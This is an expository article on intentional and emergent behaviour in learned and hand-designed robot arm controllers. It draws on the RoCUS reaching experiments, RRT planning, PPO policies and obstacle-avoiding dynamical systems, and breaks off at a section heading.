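# Intentional and emergent behaviour in learned robot controllers

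## What a robot controller is told to do, and what it is not told

A robot controller is the rule that turns what a robot senses into its next movement command. Many times a second, it takes in readings, such as joint angles and the position of a target, and outputs a small movement for each motor. Engineers write some controllers by hand, as equations or search procedures, and obtain others by machine learning, in which a computer adjusts the numbers inside a neural network until the robot does well at a task. Roboticists call a learned controller a policy.

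Either kind of controller has an objective, the quantity or condition that engineers explicitly build or train it to achieve. The objective usually specifies only a little of what the robot does. "Bring the hand to the cup" leaves open the route, the speed, the position of the elbow and the gap between the forearm and the edge of the table. Any motion the robot makes will fix all of these. Researchers who study emergent behaviour in robots investigate what determines these details, and whether engineers can find out before the robot goes to work near people.

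### Joint space and task space

There are two usual ways to describe where an arm is. Joint space uses the joint angles, so an arm with seven joints has seven coordinates. Task space uses the position of the hand in the room, which takes three coordinates, or six if the hand's orientation matters too. Kinematics, the geometry of the links and joints, connects the two descriptions. Calculating the hand's coordinates from the joint angles is routine trigonometry. Finding joint angles that put the hand at a chosen place is called inverse kinematics, and this problem may have no solution, several, or infinitely many, according to the University of Illinois' *Inverse Kinematics*.

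When an arm has more joints than its task requires, which roboticists call redundancy, there are usually infinitely many joint configurations that put the hand in the same place. A person can feel this by laying a palm flat on a table and swinging the elbow while the hand stays still. An objective defined only in terms of the hand therefore leaves the elbow's position undecided. Whether a motion counts as "short" or "direct" also depends on how it is described, because a straight line in joint space is usually a curve in task space, and vice versa.

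### Three ways to state the goal of a reach

*RoCUS* (Zhou, Booth and colleagues, 2020; revised and presented at a robotics conference in 2021) compared several controllers on the same tasks and proposed a method for finding situations that bring out a chosen behaviour. One task was reaching with a seven-joint arm, and each of the three controllers used for it receives the goal in a different form.

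A dynamical system, in this setting, is a formula that assigns a velocity to every position of the hand. The simplest is

$$\mathbf{u}(\mathbf{x}) = \mathbf{x}^* - \mathbf{x},$$

where $\mathbf{x}$ is the position of the hand, $\mathbf{x}^*$ the target and $\mathbf{u}$ the commanded velocity. The velocity always points at the target, shrinks as the hand gets closer, and vanishes only at the target itself. Mathematicians call such a point an attractor. Zhou and colleagues advanced their arm in time steps of 0.03, so in a room without obstacles each step would remove 3% of the remaining distance, and a hundred steps would leave about 5% of it. To get the hand around obstacles, they multiplied the velocity by a matrix that turns it aside near a surface.

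A motion planner works out a whole path before the robot moves. *Definition of basic motion planning* (LaValle, 2020) specifies an initial configuration and a goal configuration, which for an arm are two points in joint space. A complete planner must return a continuous, collision-free path between them or correctly report that no such path exists. Zhou and colleagues used a rapidly-exploring random tree (RRT) that first tries the straight line in joint space. If something blocks the line, the algorithm draws a random configuration, tries to link it to the nearest one already in its tree, and then tries to reach the goal from there. It accepts any collision-free chain of segments, however long or crooked. The target of a reach is a place in the room, so an inverse-kinematics routine must first convert it into joint angles, which settles part of the choice of posture before the planner starts.

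In reinforcement learning, the robot tries out movements, usually in simulation, and a formula called the reward scores the results. Training adjusts the network to increase the total reward, with later rewards counting somewhat less. For a reach, the reward can increase as the hand gets closer to the target. Zhou and colleagues trained a network that took in 22 numbers, including the joint angles, the velocity of the hand and the position of the target, and put out a movement for each of the seven joints. During training, they varied the output randomly so that the robot would explore different movements. They switched this variation off afterwards, so the finished network always produces the same movement in the same situation.

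They also used imitation learning, though not for the arm. The network learns to copy demonstrations, which are recorded examples of the task. The objective is a loss, a number that measures the mismatch with the recordings, and training reduces it.

### Intentional and emergent behaviour

Zhou and colleagues divided robot behaviours into intentional and emergent. Intentional behaviours are those that engineers specify as objectives; the term does not imply that the robot has intentions. A small final distance between hand and target is intentional for all three reaching controllers, since the attractor, the goal configuration and the reward for proximity are all ways of achieving it. Emergent behaviours are those that the objective does not explicitly specify. Zhou and colleagues give the example of a policy whose reward depends only on distance and which reaches smoothly to some targets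 and abruptly to others.

The paper uses "emergent" somewhat inconsistently. The introduction to the 2020 version counts even specified behaviours as emergent, while the taxonomy later in the same version excludes them. Zhou (2023) kept the exclusion in his doctoral thesis, *Techniques for Interpretability and Transparency of Black-Box Models*, and the distinction between specified and emergent behaviour is of little use without it.

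Even the strict definition leaves borderline cases. If a policy earns reward at every moment in proportion to how near the hand is to its target, quick and fairly direct reaches earn more than detours, although no term in the reward measures path length. Path length is still emergent, because the definition covers any behaviour that the reward does not explicitly specify. Emergent behaviour therefore need not be surprising or hard to explain, and a brief look at the reward formula is sometimes enough to account for it.

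### Putting a number on behaviour

To say that one motion is jerkier or more cautious than another, one needs a number. Zhou and colleagues wrote it as a behaviour function $b(\tau, t)$. It takes a trajectory $\tau$, the path that the robot followed in one execution (a rollout), together with the task $t$, meaning where the target and the obstacles were. Many of their measures are line integrals:

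$$b = \int_\tau V(\mathbf{x})\,ds \qquad \text{or} \qquad b = \frac{1}{\lVert\tau\rVert}\int_\tau V(\mathbf{x})\,ds .$$

$V(\mathbf{x})$ is a value attached to each point along the path, $ds$ is a tiny piece of the path, and $\lVert\tau\rVert$ is the path's total length. The integral on its own adds the values up, and dividing by the length turns the sum into an average. Zhou gives these formulas, among others:

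- Length: $b = \int_\tau 1\,ds$
- Average jerk: $b = \frac{1}{\lVert\tau\rVert}\int_\tau \lVert\dddot{\mathbf{x}}\rVert\,ds$
- Straight-line deviation: $b = \frac{1}{\lVert\tau\rVert}\int_\tau \lVert\mathbf{x} - \mathrm{proj}_{\mathbf{x}_f-\mathbf{x}_i}\mathbf{x}\rVert\,ds$
- Obstacle clearance: $b = \frac{1}{\lVert\tau\rVert}\int_\tau \min_{\mathbf{x}_o\in\mathcal{O}}\lVert\mathbf{x}-\mathbf{x}_o\rVert\,ds$

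Jerk is the rate of change of acceleration, so it is written with three dots, for a third derivative in time. High jerk means abrupt motion. In the formula for straight-line deviation, $\mathbf{x}_i$ and $\mathbf{x}_f$ are the start and end of the path, and "proj" is the point on the line between them nearest to $\mathbf{x}$. $\mathcal{O}$ is the space that obstacles fill. Zhou's list also includes a measure of legibility, which is how early an observer can tell from the motion which goal the robot is heading for. The general version averages $p(g\mid\mathbf{x})$, the probability of the true goal $g$ given the robot's current position.

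The choices made in these formulas affect what they measure. The formulas average over distance rather than time, so an abrupt start from rest adds very little to the average jerk, because the robot has barely moved. A path with an average clearance of 30 cm can still include a scrape along a table edge, so the smallest clearance is more useful to someone worried about collisions. It also matters whether the trajectory is in joint space or task space, because a hand can move smoothly while the joints behind it do not.

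"Intentional" and "emergent" are labels for measures such as these, not for whole motions. A single reach has a final distance, a length, a jerk and a clearance, and the distance can be intentional while the jerk is emergent. Adding a penalty on jerk to the reward makes jerk intentional on the same arm. The abstract of the published version of *RoCUS* (Zhou, Booth and colleagues, 2022) lists success rate, completion time and energy consumption as behaviours that objectives often include, and collision avoidance, smoothness and legibility as typically emergent. Collision avoidance is not always emergent, since the dynamical system described above has obstacle avoidance built into its formula.

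### Specified, wanted, foreseen

A behaviour that nobody specified may still be one that somebody wanted or foresaw. Whether it was specified, wanted or foreseen are separate questions that need different evidence. The objective shows whether engineers specified the behaviour. Whether anyone wanted it depends on the users. Whether anyone foresaw it depends on what people predicted before the robot moved, and the answer can differ from one engineer to the next.

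Emergent behaviour can be desirable. If a policy is rewarded only for distance and reaches smoothly, the smoothness is emergent, and most users would be glad of it. Even specialists can make emergent behaviour sound like a fault. On their project page for *RoCUS*, Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2021) warn of unintended side effects that may lead to costly failures. Behaviour can also be unspecified and hardly desirable, yet foreseen. Zhou and colleagues expected the planner to produce many motions that hide the robot's goal, because their version neither searches for the best path nor smooths the one it finds.

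Sadikoglu, Taparia and colleagues (2026), in *ROOT*, define the "behavioral gap" as the mismatch between what the user intended and what the learned policy does, as when a four-legged robot asked to trot drags its hind legs and still collects a high reward. Formally, the gap is the average over rollouts of a discrepancy $d_H(\tau, T)$ between the trajectory and the behaviour the user had in mind for task $T$. They note that $d_H$ is an implicit human criterion that a computer cannot evaluate directly, so they guide their search with a model that assesses videos of the robot. The specification does not have this difficulty, because the reward is a program that anyone can read.

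### One target, two elbows

A small example shows how an objective can leave a choice open and how something else then makes it. Take a flat arm with two links, each 1 m long, and its shoulder at the origin. Let $\theta_1$ be the angle of the upper link above the horizontal and $\theta_2$ the bend at the elbow. The hand is then at

$$x = \cos\theta_1 + \cos(\theta_1+\theta_2), \qquad y = \sin\theta_1 + \sin(\theta_1+\theta_2).$$

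The objective is to bring the hand to (1, 1). Two sets of joint angles achieve this: (0°, 90°), with the elbow at (1, 0) and the forearm pointing straight up, and (90°, −90°), with the elbow at (0, 1) and the forearm horizontal. Selig (1992), in *Introductory Robotics*, calls these two configurations postures and notes that they merge into one only where the arm is fully stretched or fully folded. The arm has no redundancy, since it has two joints for two coordinates, but there is still a choice between the two postures.

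Suppose the controller reduces the distance to the target by following the gradient, the direction in joint space in which the distance changes fastest. If the arm starts fully stretched at 45°, with joint angles (45°, 0°), the hand is about 0.59 m beyond the target, on the line from the shoulder through the target. A tiny turn of either joint moves the hand at right angles to that line, which to first order leaves the distance unchanged. The gradient is therefore zero, and the controller does not move the arm.

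Bending the elbow by 1° makes the gradient nonzero. Small downhill steps then lead to (0°, 90°) if the bend is +1° and to (90°, −90°) if it is −1°. Both bends leave the hand at exactly the same distance from the target (about a tenth of a millimetre farther away than before), so the objective cannot determine which posture results. That depends on whatever set the direction of the bend.

The arm's posture also matters in practice. Suppose the shoulder turns back 1° for every 2° of bend at the elbow. The hand then moves to the target along the same straight line in both postures. With the same timing, the hand's path length, jerk, straight-line deviation and clearance from any obstacle are also identical, so an engineer who recorded only the hand would see no difference. But if there is a lamp at (0, 1.2), one posture leaves 20 cm between the lamp and the arm at the end of the reach, and the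 other leaves more than a metre.

### Where the one degree comes from

Zhou and colleagues name three possible sources of emergent behaviour: the robot's kinematic structure, randomness in training, and the model's inductive bias. In the example, any of the three could determine the posture.

If the elbow bends only one way, as a human elbow does, the arm's kinematics rule out one of the two elbow positions that would otherwise reach the target. Every controller that reaches the target will therefore use the other.

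Training noise is the randomness in learning, which comes from the network's initial weights, the order of the data, variation in the simulator, and exploratory actions. A number called the seed fixes these random choices for one training run, and a new seed gives a new run of the same training procedure. If the first bend of the elbow is random, one run may end with a policy that always uses (0°, 90°) and the next with a policy that always uses (90°, −90°). Each policy would be consistent, so someone who saw only one of them could easily mistake its posture for a design decision.

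Inductive bias is a method's tendency to reach some solutions rather than others that fit the objective equally well. Northwestern University's *Inverse Kinematics of Open Chains* explains that numerical inverse kinematics, for example, needs an initial guess and finds only one of the solutions. If a programmer always starts a deterministic routine of small downhill steps from a slightly positive elbow angle, it will return (0°, 90°) every time, even though the arm could also use the other solution.

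The list is a useful starting point, but it is incomplete. For instance, a controller that copies demonstrations can also inherit features of the recordings, a source that is neither geometry nor chance.

### Testing for a cause

An experiment can distinguish these explanations by changing one suspected source, holding the rest fixed, and checking whether the behaviour changes. Watching the robot is not enough, because any of the sources can produce the same posture on every reach. Removing the stop in the elbow or mirroring the arm, then training again by the same recipe, tests kinematics. Changing only the seed tests training noise. Changing the method while keeping the arm and the objective tests inductive bias, but each method needs several seeds so that chance variation is not mistaken for a difference between methods.

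If chance alone picks between two equally likely postures, two runs will agree half of the time, so a single repeat with the same result is almost no evidence against noise. Five runs would all agree only one time in sixteen. It can also be hard to hold the rest fixed. For example, an arm with a different number of joints needs a network of a different size, so the old seed no longer produces the old initial weights.

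Causes can also act together. Zhou and colleagues' dynamical system reached targets on one side of a table divider but failed on the other, which they attributed to the arm's asymmetric structure. The difference disappeared when they widened the safety margin along the divider's edges to 20 cm without changing the arm. This result is consistent with their explanation, but it shows that the asymmetry caused failures only in combination with a thin margin.

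A negative result needs similar care. Suppose that a stop lets the elbow bend only one way, and that the method would have chosen that bend anyway. Removing the stop then leaves the posture unchanged, but this doesn't show that the stop was unable to determine the posture. With the stop in place, no other method could have produced a different one.

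## Reaching under a divided table: three controllers on one arm

Zhou and colleagues ran their arm experiment in PyBullet, a physics simulator, with a model of the Franka Panda, a research arm with seven rotating joints. The arm stands at one long edge of a table with a T-shaped divider. The targets lie under the crossbar of the T, to the left or right of its stem, so the hand has to get past the edge of the crossbar and reach underneath. A planner, a dynamical system and a trained neural network each drove the arm to such targets. Because all three used the same arm, differences in their motions should come from the controllers, though similarities may come from the arm.

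For each run, the simulation drew a target at random from two boxes, one on each side of the stem. Each box is 45 cm wide, 50 cm deep and 35 cm high, and begins 5 cm from the centre line. The boxes are mirror images, so the targets themselves do not make any controller perform better on one side.

The starting pose is less clear. Every run begins from the same configuration above the table according to the main text, but the appendix describes the planner as starting with the arm lowered on the same side as the target. This matters because the starting pose helps determine whether a direct path exists.

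### What each controller computes

Zhou and colleagues trained the network with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a widely used reinforcement-learning algorithm. PPO runs the current policy, estimates how much better or worse each action turned out than expected, and adjusts the network so that the better actions become more probable. Azimi, Farrahi and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Action Spaces in Reinforcement Learning for Vision-based Robotic Manipulation*, write the quantity that training increases as

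$$L(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\left[\min\left(\rho_t H_t,\ \mathrm{clip}(\rho_t,\, 1-\epsilon,\, 1+\epsilon)\, H_t\right)\right].$$

$H_t$ is the estimated advantage of the action at time $t$, meaning how much better it was than the policy's average. $\rho_t$ is the probability of that action under the new network, with weights $\theta$, divided by its probability under the old one. The clip keeps this ratio between $1-\epsilon$ and $1+\epsilon$. Once an update has made a good action more probable by a factor of $1+\epsilon$, raising its probability further doesn't increase the objective, so no single batch of experience can change the policy very much.

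The network's 22 inputs are the seven joint angles, the position, orientation and velocity of the hand (three numbers each), the position of the target, and the vector from the hand to the target. Two layers of 200 units each connect these inputs to the seven joint movements, each capped at 0.05 per step (about 3° if the unit is radians). The network has roughly 46,000 adjustable weights. None of the inputs describes the divider. Since the divider never moves, training can still produce a policy that avoids it, but the network would receive no signal if somebody moved it.

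The dynamical system steers a single point, the tip of the hand. At each time step it computes a new position for the tip, and an inverse-kinematics routine finds joint angles that put it there. The system has no term for the elbow or the forearm, so their positions depend on which joint angles the routine finds.

The planner uses the same routine only once, for its goal configuration.

| Controller | What it computes | Inverse kinematics | Random draws during a reach |
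|---|---|---|---|
| Trained network | Seven joint movements per step | None | None |
| Dynamical system | Velocity of the hand's tip | At every step | None |
| Random-tree planner (RRT) | A whole path in joint space | Once, for the goal | Yes |

### The random tree, step by step

The version of RRT that Zhou and colleagues used works as follows:

1. Store the start configuration as the root of a tree.
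2. Check the straight line in joint space from the start to the goal. If the arm hits nothing along it, return this line as the path.
3. Otherwise, draw a random configuration, with each joint angle uniform between that joint's limits.
4. Find the configuration in the tree that is nearest to the draw, and check the straight line between them. If the arm would hit something, discard the draw and go back to step 3.
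5. Add the draw to the tree and check the straight line from it to the goal. If the line is clear, return the chain of segments from the root to the goal. If not, go back to step 3.

Under the usual conditions, the search is probabilistically complete, meaning that if a path exists, the search finds one in finite time with probability 1. The length of the path depends on the random draws.

A two-joint arm starts at (0°, 0°) and must reach (90°, 0°), but an obstacle blocks the straight 90° path between them. Suppose the segments from the start to the first draw and from there to the goal are clear. If the first draw is (30°, 60°), the algorithm returns a path about 152° long. If it is (45°, −120°), the path is about 256° long. Both paths are collision-free, but the algorithm never compares them because it stops at the first path it finds.

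Having seven joints makes the detours worse. If each joint can turn through 300°, two random configurations differ by an average of 100° in each joint. A single random waypoint therefore tends to swing the whole arm a long way, including joints that didn't need to move for the reach, and the next segment has to swing those joints back.

Nobody trains the planner, so this randomness does not come from training. Zhou and colleagues list all the random draws in a run, including the discarded ones, and call this list a growth. The start, the goal and the growth completely determine the path. An engineer can check the role of chance by sending the arm to the same target twice. With new draws, the planner will usually take a different detour, while the trained network will repeat its motion exactly.

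The list of kinematics, training randomness and inductive bias therefore does not include the source of a particular detour. Detours occur at all because of a bias in the method, which accepts the first path it finds.

### One target, many goals

The arm is redundant, so if the hand can take any orientation, the arm's posture can vary in four dimensions while the hand stays at a target under the divider. The inverse-kinematics routine, from the software package Klamp't, returns only one of these postures, and the planner has to end its path there, even if another would be easier to reach.

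The two-link arm of the previous section has two solutions for its target at (1, 1), one with the elbow at (1, 0) and one with the elbow at (0, 1). If a pillar with a radius of 25 cm stands at (0, 1.2), the second solution is impossible because the elbow would be inside the pillar. The first is still available, and the arm can reach it from the stretched starting pose along a straight line in joint space. Which solution the routine returns therefore determines whether the planner's problem is easy or impossible.

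Zhou and colleagues replaced impossible goals. If the solution was in collision, they simulated the arm pushing towards it until the arm came to rest, then made the resting pose the new goal. The planner can then meet its objective exactly and still leave the hand short of the original target. The final distance is an intentional behaviour for this controller only to the extent that the converted goal represents the original target.

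### Smoothing and optimal planning

Engineers often shorten an RRT path after the search, a step called smoothing. Zhou and colleagues left their arm paths unsmoothed because they wanted to examine the planner without this step. In a separate navigation task, they smoothed the planner's paths by dividing each one into points and repeatedly moving every point to the midpoint between its two neighbours, unless this caused a collision. This tightens the path like a string and leaves it close to the corners of obstacles.

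Smoothing removes much of the excess length but usually keeps the path on the same side of the obstacle. In the two-joint example, the arm passes the obstacle with its second joint bent one way on the 152° path and the other way on the 256° path. Smoothing shortens both paths, but a small adjustment cannot move a path through the obstacle to the other side, so the first random draw still determines which way round the arm goes.

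Optimal planners consider path length during the search. Karaman and Frazzoli introduced one called RRT\* in *Sampling-based Algorithms for Optimal Motion Planning* (2011). When RRT\* adds a configuration to its tree, it links it to whichever nearby configuration gives the shortest route from the start. It then relinks any neighbours that would have a shorter route through the new configuration. Karaman and Frazzoli proved that the algorithm is asymptotically optimal, which means that the length of its best path approaches the minimum as the number of samples grows.

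Plain RRT does not have this property. In *Incremental Sampling-based Algorithms for Optimal Motion Planning* (2010), the same two researchers showed that it almost surely converges to a suboptimal path. More samples add branches to the tree, but the algorithm never revises existing links.

With path length as the cost, RRT\* makes length an intentional behaviour instead of an emergent one. Midpoint smoothing is closer to the borderline, because it is used to shorten the path but its rule doesn't include length. The planner's other behaviours stay unspecified. If the cost is length in joint space, the length of the hand's path is still emergent, because a short path for the joints can be a wide arc for the hand. The posture at the target still comes from inverse kinematics. Clearance may even get worse, because the shortest way round an obstacle touches it. The 2011 analysis also leaves out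 differential constraints, such as limits on acceleration, so an optimal path can have corners that a real arm could take only by stopping or jerking.

### How far the hand travels

Zhou and colleagues report two behaviour measures for the arm, "Straight" and "EE Dist" ("EE" means end effector, here the hand). For each, they give separate averages over random targets and over targets that their sampling method selected to make the measure small.

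| Controller | Straight: random targets | Straight: selected targets | EE Dist: random targets | EE Dist: selected targets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained network | 0.858 | 0.762 | 0.958 | 0.691 |
| Dynamical system | 0.980 | 0.913 | 0.934 | 0.623 |
| RRT | 1.223 | 0.897 | 3.741 | 1.192 |

The "EE Dist" row probably gives the total distance that the hand travels. It cannot be the final distance from the hand to the target, because the Panda reaches about 85 cm and its hand could not finish 3.741 m from a target on the same table. Zhou and colleagues searched for targets that minimise the total distance travelled, for both the planner and the network. In his thesis, Zhou also plots the values sampled in the search on the network. They lie between about 0.4 and 1.2, which fits the average of 0.691.

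On this reading, the planner moved the hand almost four times as far as the network did on random targets. Even on the targets that suited the planner best, the hand travelled 1.192 m on average, farther than the network moved it for an ordinary target. Path length is emergent for both controllers, but only the network is penalised for detours, through a lower reward.

The dynamical system's 0.934 m is harder to interpret. Zhou and colleagues left this controller out of their analysis of hand movement because it failed so often. A hand that gets stuck halfway has a short path, so the figure is weak evidence of efficiency unless it comes from the repaired version.

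"Straight" is the average deviation from a straight line, and it must refer to joint space, because the network's reported figure of 0.858 is too large to be the hand's deviation in metres. A hand that moves a distance $d$ away from the line between its start and its end has to travel at least $2d$, out and back. The network's hand travelled 0.958 m on average, so its average deviation could not exceed 0.479 m. In joint space the unit would be radians, and 0.858 radians is about 49°, spread over seven joints.

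A direct path in joint space has a deviation of zero. The planner's deviation still averaged 0.897 on targets selected for small deviation, so most of those runs cannot have been direct. Direct paths seem to reach only a small part of the target region.

### Left targets and right targets

Zhou and colleagues searched for the targets that the planner reached with the least hand movement and found a strong bias toward the left. From the initial pose, the arm could reach some regions on the left by following a straight line in joint space, but every goal on the right needed at least one intermediate configuration. The same search on the trained network showed no such bias.

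A room that looks symmetric can be asymmetric in joint space, where the obstacle is the set of all joint configurations in which any part of the arm touches the table or the divider. The shape of this set depends on the arm's link lengths, joint axis directions and position, as well as on the furniture. Zhou and colleagues concluded that the left side is much less congested in joint space than the right. They added that the network had learned efficient motions for both sides, but that engineers may need to account for the imbalance explicitly when designing other kinds of controller.

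The dynamical system failed mainly because of the arm behind the hand. It guarantees only that a point will reach the target without touching an obstacle, so Zhou and colleagues had to allow for the size of the hand, which measures 6.3 by 20.7 by 14 cm. They enlarged the divider, because a sphere around the hand would have closed off much of the space under the crossbar. They added 10 cm at the divider's edges, about half the length of the hand, and 7 cm to its width. With this margin, the hand alone reached the target in every run, but fewer than 15% of runs succeeded when inverse kinematics made the whole arm follow the hand.

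All the successful reaches were to the left, but most reaches to the left also failed. Half of the random targets fall on each side, so a total success rate below 15% means that fewer than 30% of the reaches to the left succeeded.

Zhou and colleagues concluded that the forearm or elbow caught on the edge of the divider while the hand avoided it. This is plausible, because the method checks for collisions only at the hand. They extended the margin at the edges from 10 cm to 20 cm, so the hand took a wider route and the rest of the arm followed. They call the improvement drastic but give no success rate for the repaired controller. Their evidence is a plot of the targets where the hand finished closest to its goal, which lay on both sides of the divider after the repair.

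### Which side is the hand heading for?

For this task, Zhou and colleagues used a narrow version of legibility. They measured how far the hand strayed across the centre line, away from the side where the target was:

$$V(\mathbf{x}) = -\max(\tilde{x}, 0),$$

where $\tilde{x}$ is the sideways position of the hand, with the wrong side counted as positive. A motion that never crosses the centre line scores zero, the best possible value, and the score falls as the hand spends more of its path farther over on the wrong side. The measure cannot detect confusion between two targets on the same side. If the hand first heads for the front of the left box and then turns to the back, an onlooker may well guess wrong, but the score is still perfect.

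The researchers found no illegible motion by the trained network across 2,000 targets. They had mostly expected this because the reward was based on distance, and crossing to the wrong side takes the hand farther from the target.

As they had also expected, the planner often produced illegible motions. A random waypoint can put the hand anywhere within reach, including the wrong side of the stem. The targets that led to such motions were spread fairly evenly over the right side but concentrated at the far back on the left. This fits the earlier finding, since targets with a direct path need no waypoint. A person working beside this robot would find its motions harder to anticipate on one side of the table than on the other, although the planner's objective is the same for both.

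### Is the arm's geometry the cause?

Zhou and colleagues attribute the imbalance in both the planner and the dynamical system to the asymmetric kinematic structure of the arm. Although these two controllers are very different, they share the inverse-kinematics routine as well as the arm, so their results are not independent evidence that the arm is the cause. The trained network, the only one of the three that does not use the routine, showed no imbalance. The results therefore fit a bias in the routine about as well as a bias in the arm. For example, if the routine tended to return postures with the elbow out to one side, the arm might pass the divider easily on the left but catch on it on the right.

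The layout of the Panda gives another reason for doubt. Four of its joints twist the arm and three bend it, and when the first three twisting joints are at zero, all the links lie in one vertical plane. Reversing the sign of the twisting angles mirrors the pose of the links, and these joints can turn equally far in both directions. Every posture on the left therefore has a mirror image on the right, apart from details such as the angle of the hand's attachment. The links and joints could hardly favour one side on their own, so any preference has to come from something else, such as a starting pose with the elbow to one side, an off-centre base, or the solutions that the inverse-kinematics routine returns.

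The starting pose and the position of the base are still loosely matters of geometry, so the explanation by Zhou and colleagues may be broadly right. But an engineer would respond differently to each. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of learning and control in robots, points out that moving the base, changing the tool or moving a shelf may overcome limitations that further training cannot. Moving the base a few centimetres could help every controller if the base is the problem, but it may do nothing if the problem is the routine.

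The success of the wider margin supports the diagnosis that a link caught on the divider. It is weak evidence about why the left side was favoured, because a wider margin would keep the forearm off the divider under any of these explanations.

Zhou and colleagues did not mirror the arm or the task, but doing so would be more informative. One could reflect the starting pose and base position across the centre line and keep the inverse-kinematics routine unchanged. If the easy side moved from left to right, the starting pose or the base position would be responsible; if it stayed on the left, the routine would be the likely cause. Another test would be to compute several hundred inverse-kinematics solutions for each target, instead of one, and count how many have a clear straight line from the start. If direct paths then appeared on the right, the claim that every right-hand goal needs a detour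 would be true only of the goals the routine happened to choose.

The comparison with the trained network also has a gap, because Zhou and colleagues do not state how many networks they trained. If they trained only one, its even treatment of the two sides could be a regular result of PPO on this task or an accident of that training run. A few more runs with new seeds would show which.

### Commands for the joints and commands for the hand

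The network in this experiment outputs joint movements, but a policy can also output hand movements and use inverse kinematics to compute the joint movements. Roboticists call this choice the action space. It is part of the method, since the reward can stay the same whichever option is used. Any effect it has on unspecified behaviour is therefore a case of inductive bias, though the arm's geometry may also contribute.

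*Redundancy-aware Action Spaces for Robot Learning* (2024) describes a problem very like that of the dynamical system. A policy that commands only the pose of the hand on a seven-joint arm cannot control the redundant joint, which leads to collisions in confined spaces such as cupboards. Commanding the joints avoids this because it controls the whole arm, but the policy then tends to need more training data, since its outputs no longer correspond directly to positions in the room.

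Azimi and colleagues also used a Panda arm and PPO, and compared four action spaces. The tasks were to pick up or push a small block using camera images. A policy's output was either a change in the hand's pose, the hand's velocity, a change in the joint angles, or the joint velocities. For hand commands, an inverse-kinematics routine computed the joint angles, and an extra output controlled the arm's seventh joint to remove the redundancy. The researchers trained the policies in simulation and then ran them on a real arm. Joint velocities gave the smoothest motion and the best performance. The researchers also describe an earlier study by Aljalbout and colleagues, which included reaching on the same arm and whose results also favoured joint velocities.

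This is good evidence that unspecified behaviour depends on more than the reward. The reward for picking includes the block's position and orientation, its distance from the gripper, contact with the floor, and a successful lift. The reward for pushing includes the block's movement, its distance from the hand, and contact with the floor. Neither reward includes smoothness, so the differences in smoothness between the four versions were emergent.

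Part of the advantage of joint velocities on the real arm could come from smaller commands, which generally mean gentler motion, rather than from the action space itself. Azimi and colleagues multiplied each policy's outputs by a scaling factor, and changed the factors when they moved from simulation to the real arm. For picking, they cut joint velocities to a fifth of their simulated scale and changes in hand pose to two fifths, but slightly raised the factor for changes in joint angle, from 0.05 to 0.06.

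The results for imitation learning are more mixed. In *Demystifying Action Space Design for Robotic Manipulation Policies*, Feng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) trained more than 500 models and ran over 13,000 rollouts on real robots. They compared joint commands with hand commands, and absolute commands, which specify where to go, with delta commands, which specify how far to move. A policy that commands the joints must learn the arm's geometry from examples, while one that commands the hand relies on an inverse-kinematics routine, which can become unstable in some poses and accumulate errors.

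The average progress scores below are from three tasks on a single arm. "Regression" is a network trained to predict the demonstrated action directly, and "flow matching" is a network trained to turn random noise into an action step by step.

| Commands | Regression | Flow matching |
|---|---|---|
| Hand, absolute | 69.0 | 74.0 |
| Joints, absolute | 77.3 | 85.0 |
| Hand, delta | 89.6 | 91.4 |
| Joints, delta | 88.0 | 95.9 |

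Joint commands did better in three of the four comparisons. In the fourth, which used delta commands and regression, hand commands scored 1.6 points higher, which is less than the standard error of either score. Switching from absolute to delta commands made a larger difference, about 11 to 21 points. Feng and colleagues favour joint commands when there is plenty of data and training, and hand commands when a policy has to transfer to another robot. The progress scores measure how much of the task the robot completed, which is the intended result, so they do not show whether the arm's elbow position or route differed between the two kinds of policy.

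Other researchers vary the arm itself. *RoboMorpher* (2026) addresses the problem that the same joint command moves different robots differently. Its method pretrains part of a policy to predict the positions of a robot's links from its body and joint state, using 40 million such pairs. This gives the policy information about the arm's geometry that the network under the divided table had to learn by trial and error.

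*AnyBody* (2025) is a benchmark that trains agents to reach with many different robot bodies, which is close to the experiment needed to test kinematic explanations. However, it scores reaching by the average reward for being near the goal, relative to an agent that acts at random. Two agents could get the same score even if they passed an obstacle on opposite sides, or if one reached with its elbow up and the other with its elbow down. Testing whether a change of body changes such habits would require recording the trajectories and computing the behaviour measures from them.

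## Steering around obstacles with a dynamical system

The dynamical system that left the Panda arm caught on the table divider is mathematically proven to bring a single moving point to its target without a collision. Even for a point, the proof doesn't determine most of the route.

The controller is a velocity field: without obstacles, the velocity at each position is $\mathbf{u}(\mathbf{x}) = \mathbf{x}^* - \mathbf{x}$. Huber, Billard and Slotine (2019), in *Avoidance of Convex and Concave Obstacles with Convergence ensured through Contraction*, modify this velocity near an obstacle, a step they call modulation:

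1. Pick a reference point inside the obstacle, such as its centre. Split the velocity into a part along the line from the reference point to the robot and a part parallel to the obstacle's surface.
2. Multiply the first part by $1 - 1/\Gamma$ and the second by $1 + 1/\Gamma$.
3. Add the two parts together again.

$\Gamma$ measures distance from the obstacle, starting at 1 on the surface and growing as the robot moves away. Far from the obstacle, both factors are close to 1, so the velocity hardly changes. On the surface, the factors are 0 and 2, so the robot can only slide along it. With several obstacles, the method computes a modified velocity for each and averages the speeds and directions separately, giving the nearest obstacle the most weight.

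### What the proof covers

Huber and colleagues prove that the robot never enters a fixed obstacle, because the velocity at the obstacle's surface has no inward component. They also prove that the robot converges to the target from every starting position outside the obstacle, except those on the line that runs from the target through the reference point and out the far side of the obstacle.

The proof assumes a robot without size or mass. The obstacle must be star-shaped, meaning every ray from the reference point crosses its boundary only once. The controller must also know the obstacle's shape and position. To use the method on a seven-joint arm, Huber and colleagues treated the robot as a sphere around the gripper and enlarged the obstacles by the sphere's radius. A follow-up, *Avoiding Dense and Dynamic Obstacles in Enclosed Spaces* (2021), still concentrates on two-dimensional motion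 and simplified arms.

The proof doesn't limit how close the robot comes to the obstacle or how fast it passes. Take a round pillar of radius 1 m centred at the origin, with a target at (5, 0), and let $\Gamma$ be the distance from the pillar's centre in metres. At (0, 1.1), 10 cm from the surface, the plain rule gives a speed of 5.1 m/s. Modulation raises it to 9.5 m/s, because nearly all of the motion there is parallel to the surface. The robot therefore speeds up near the pillar. Huber and colleagues warn that ignoring inertia might lead to collisions in confined spaces and at higher speeds. They note that engineers can choose other factors to preserve the speed in a given direction.

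### Approaching head-on

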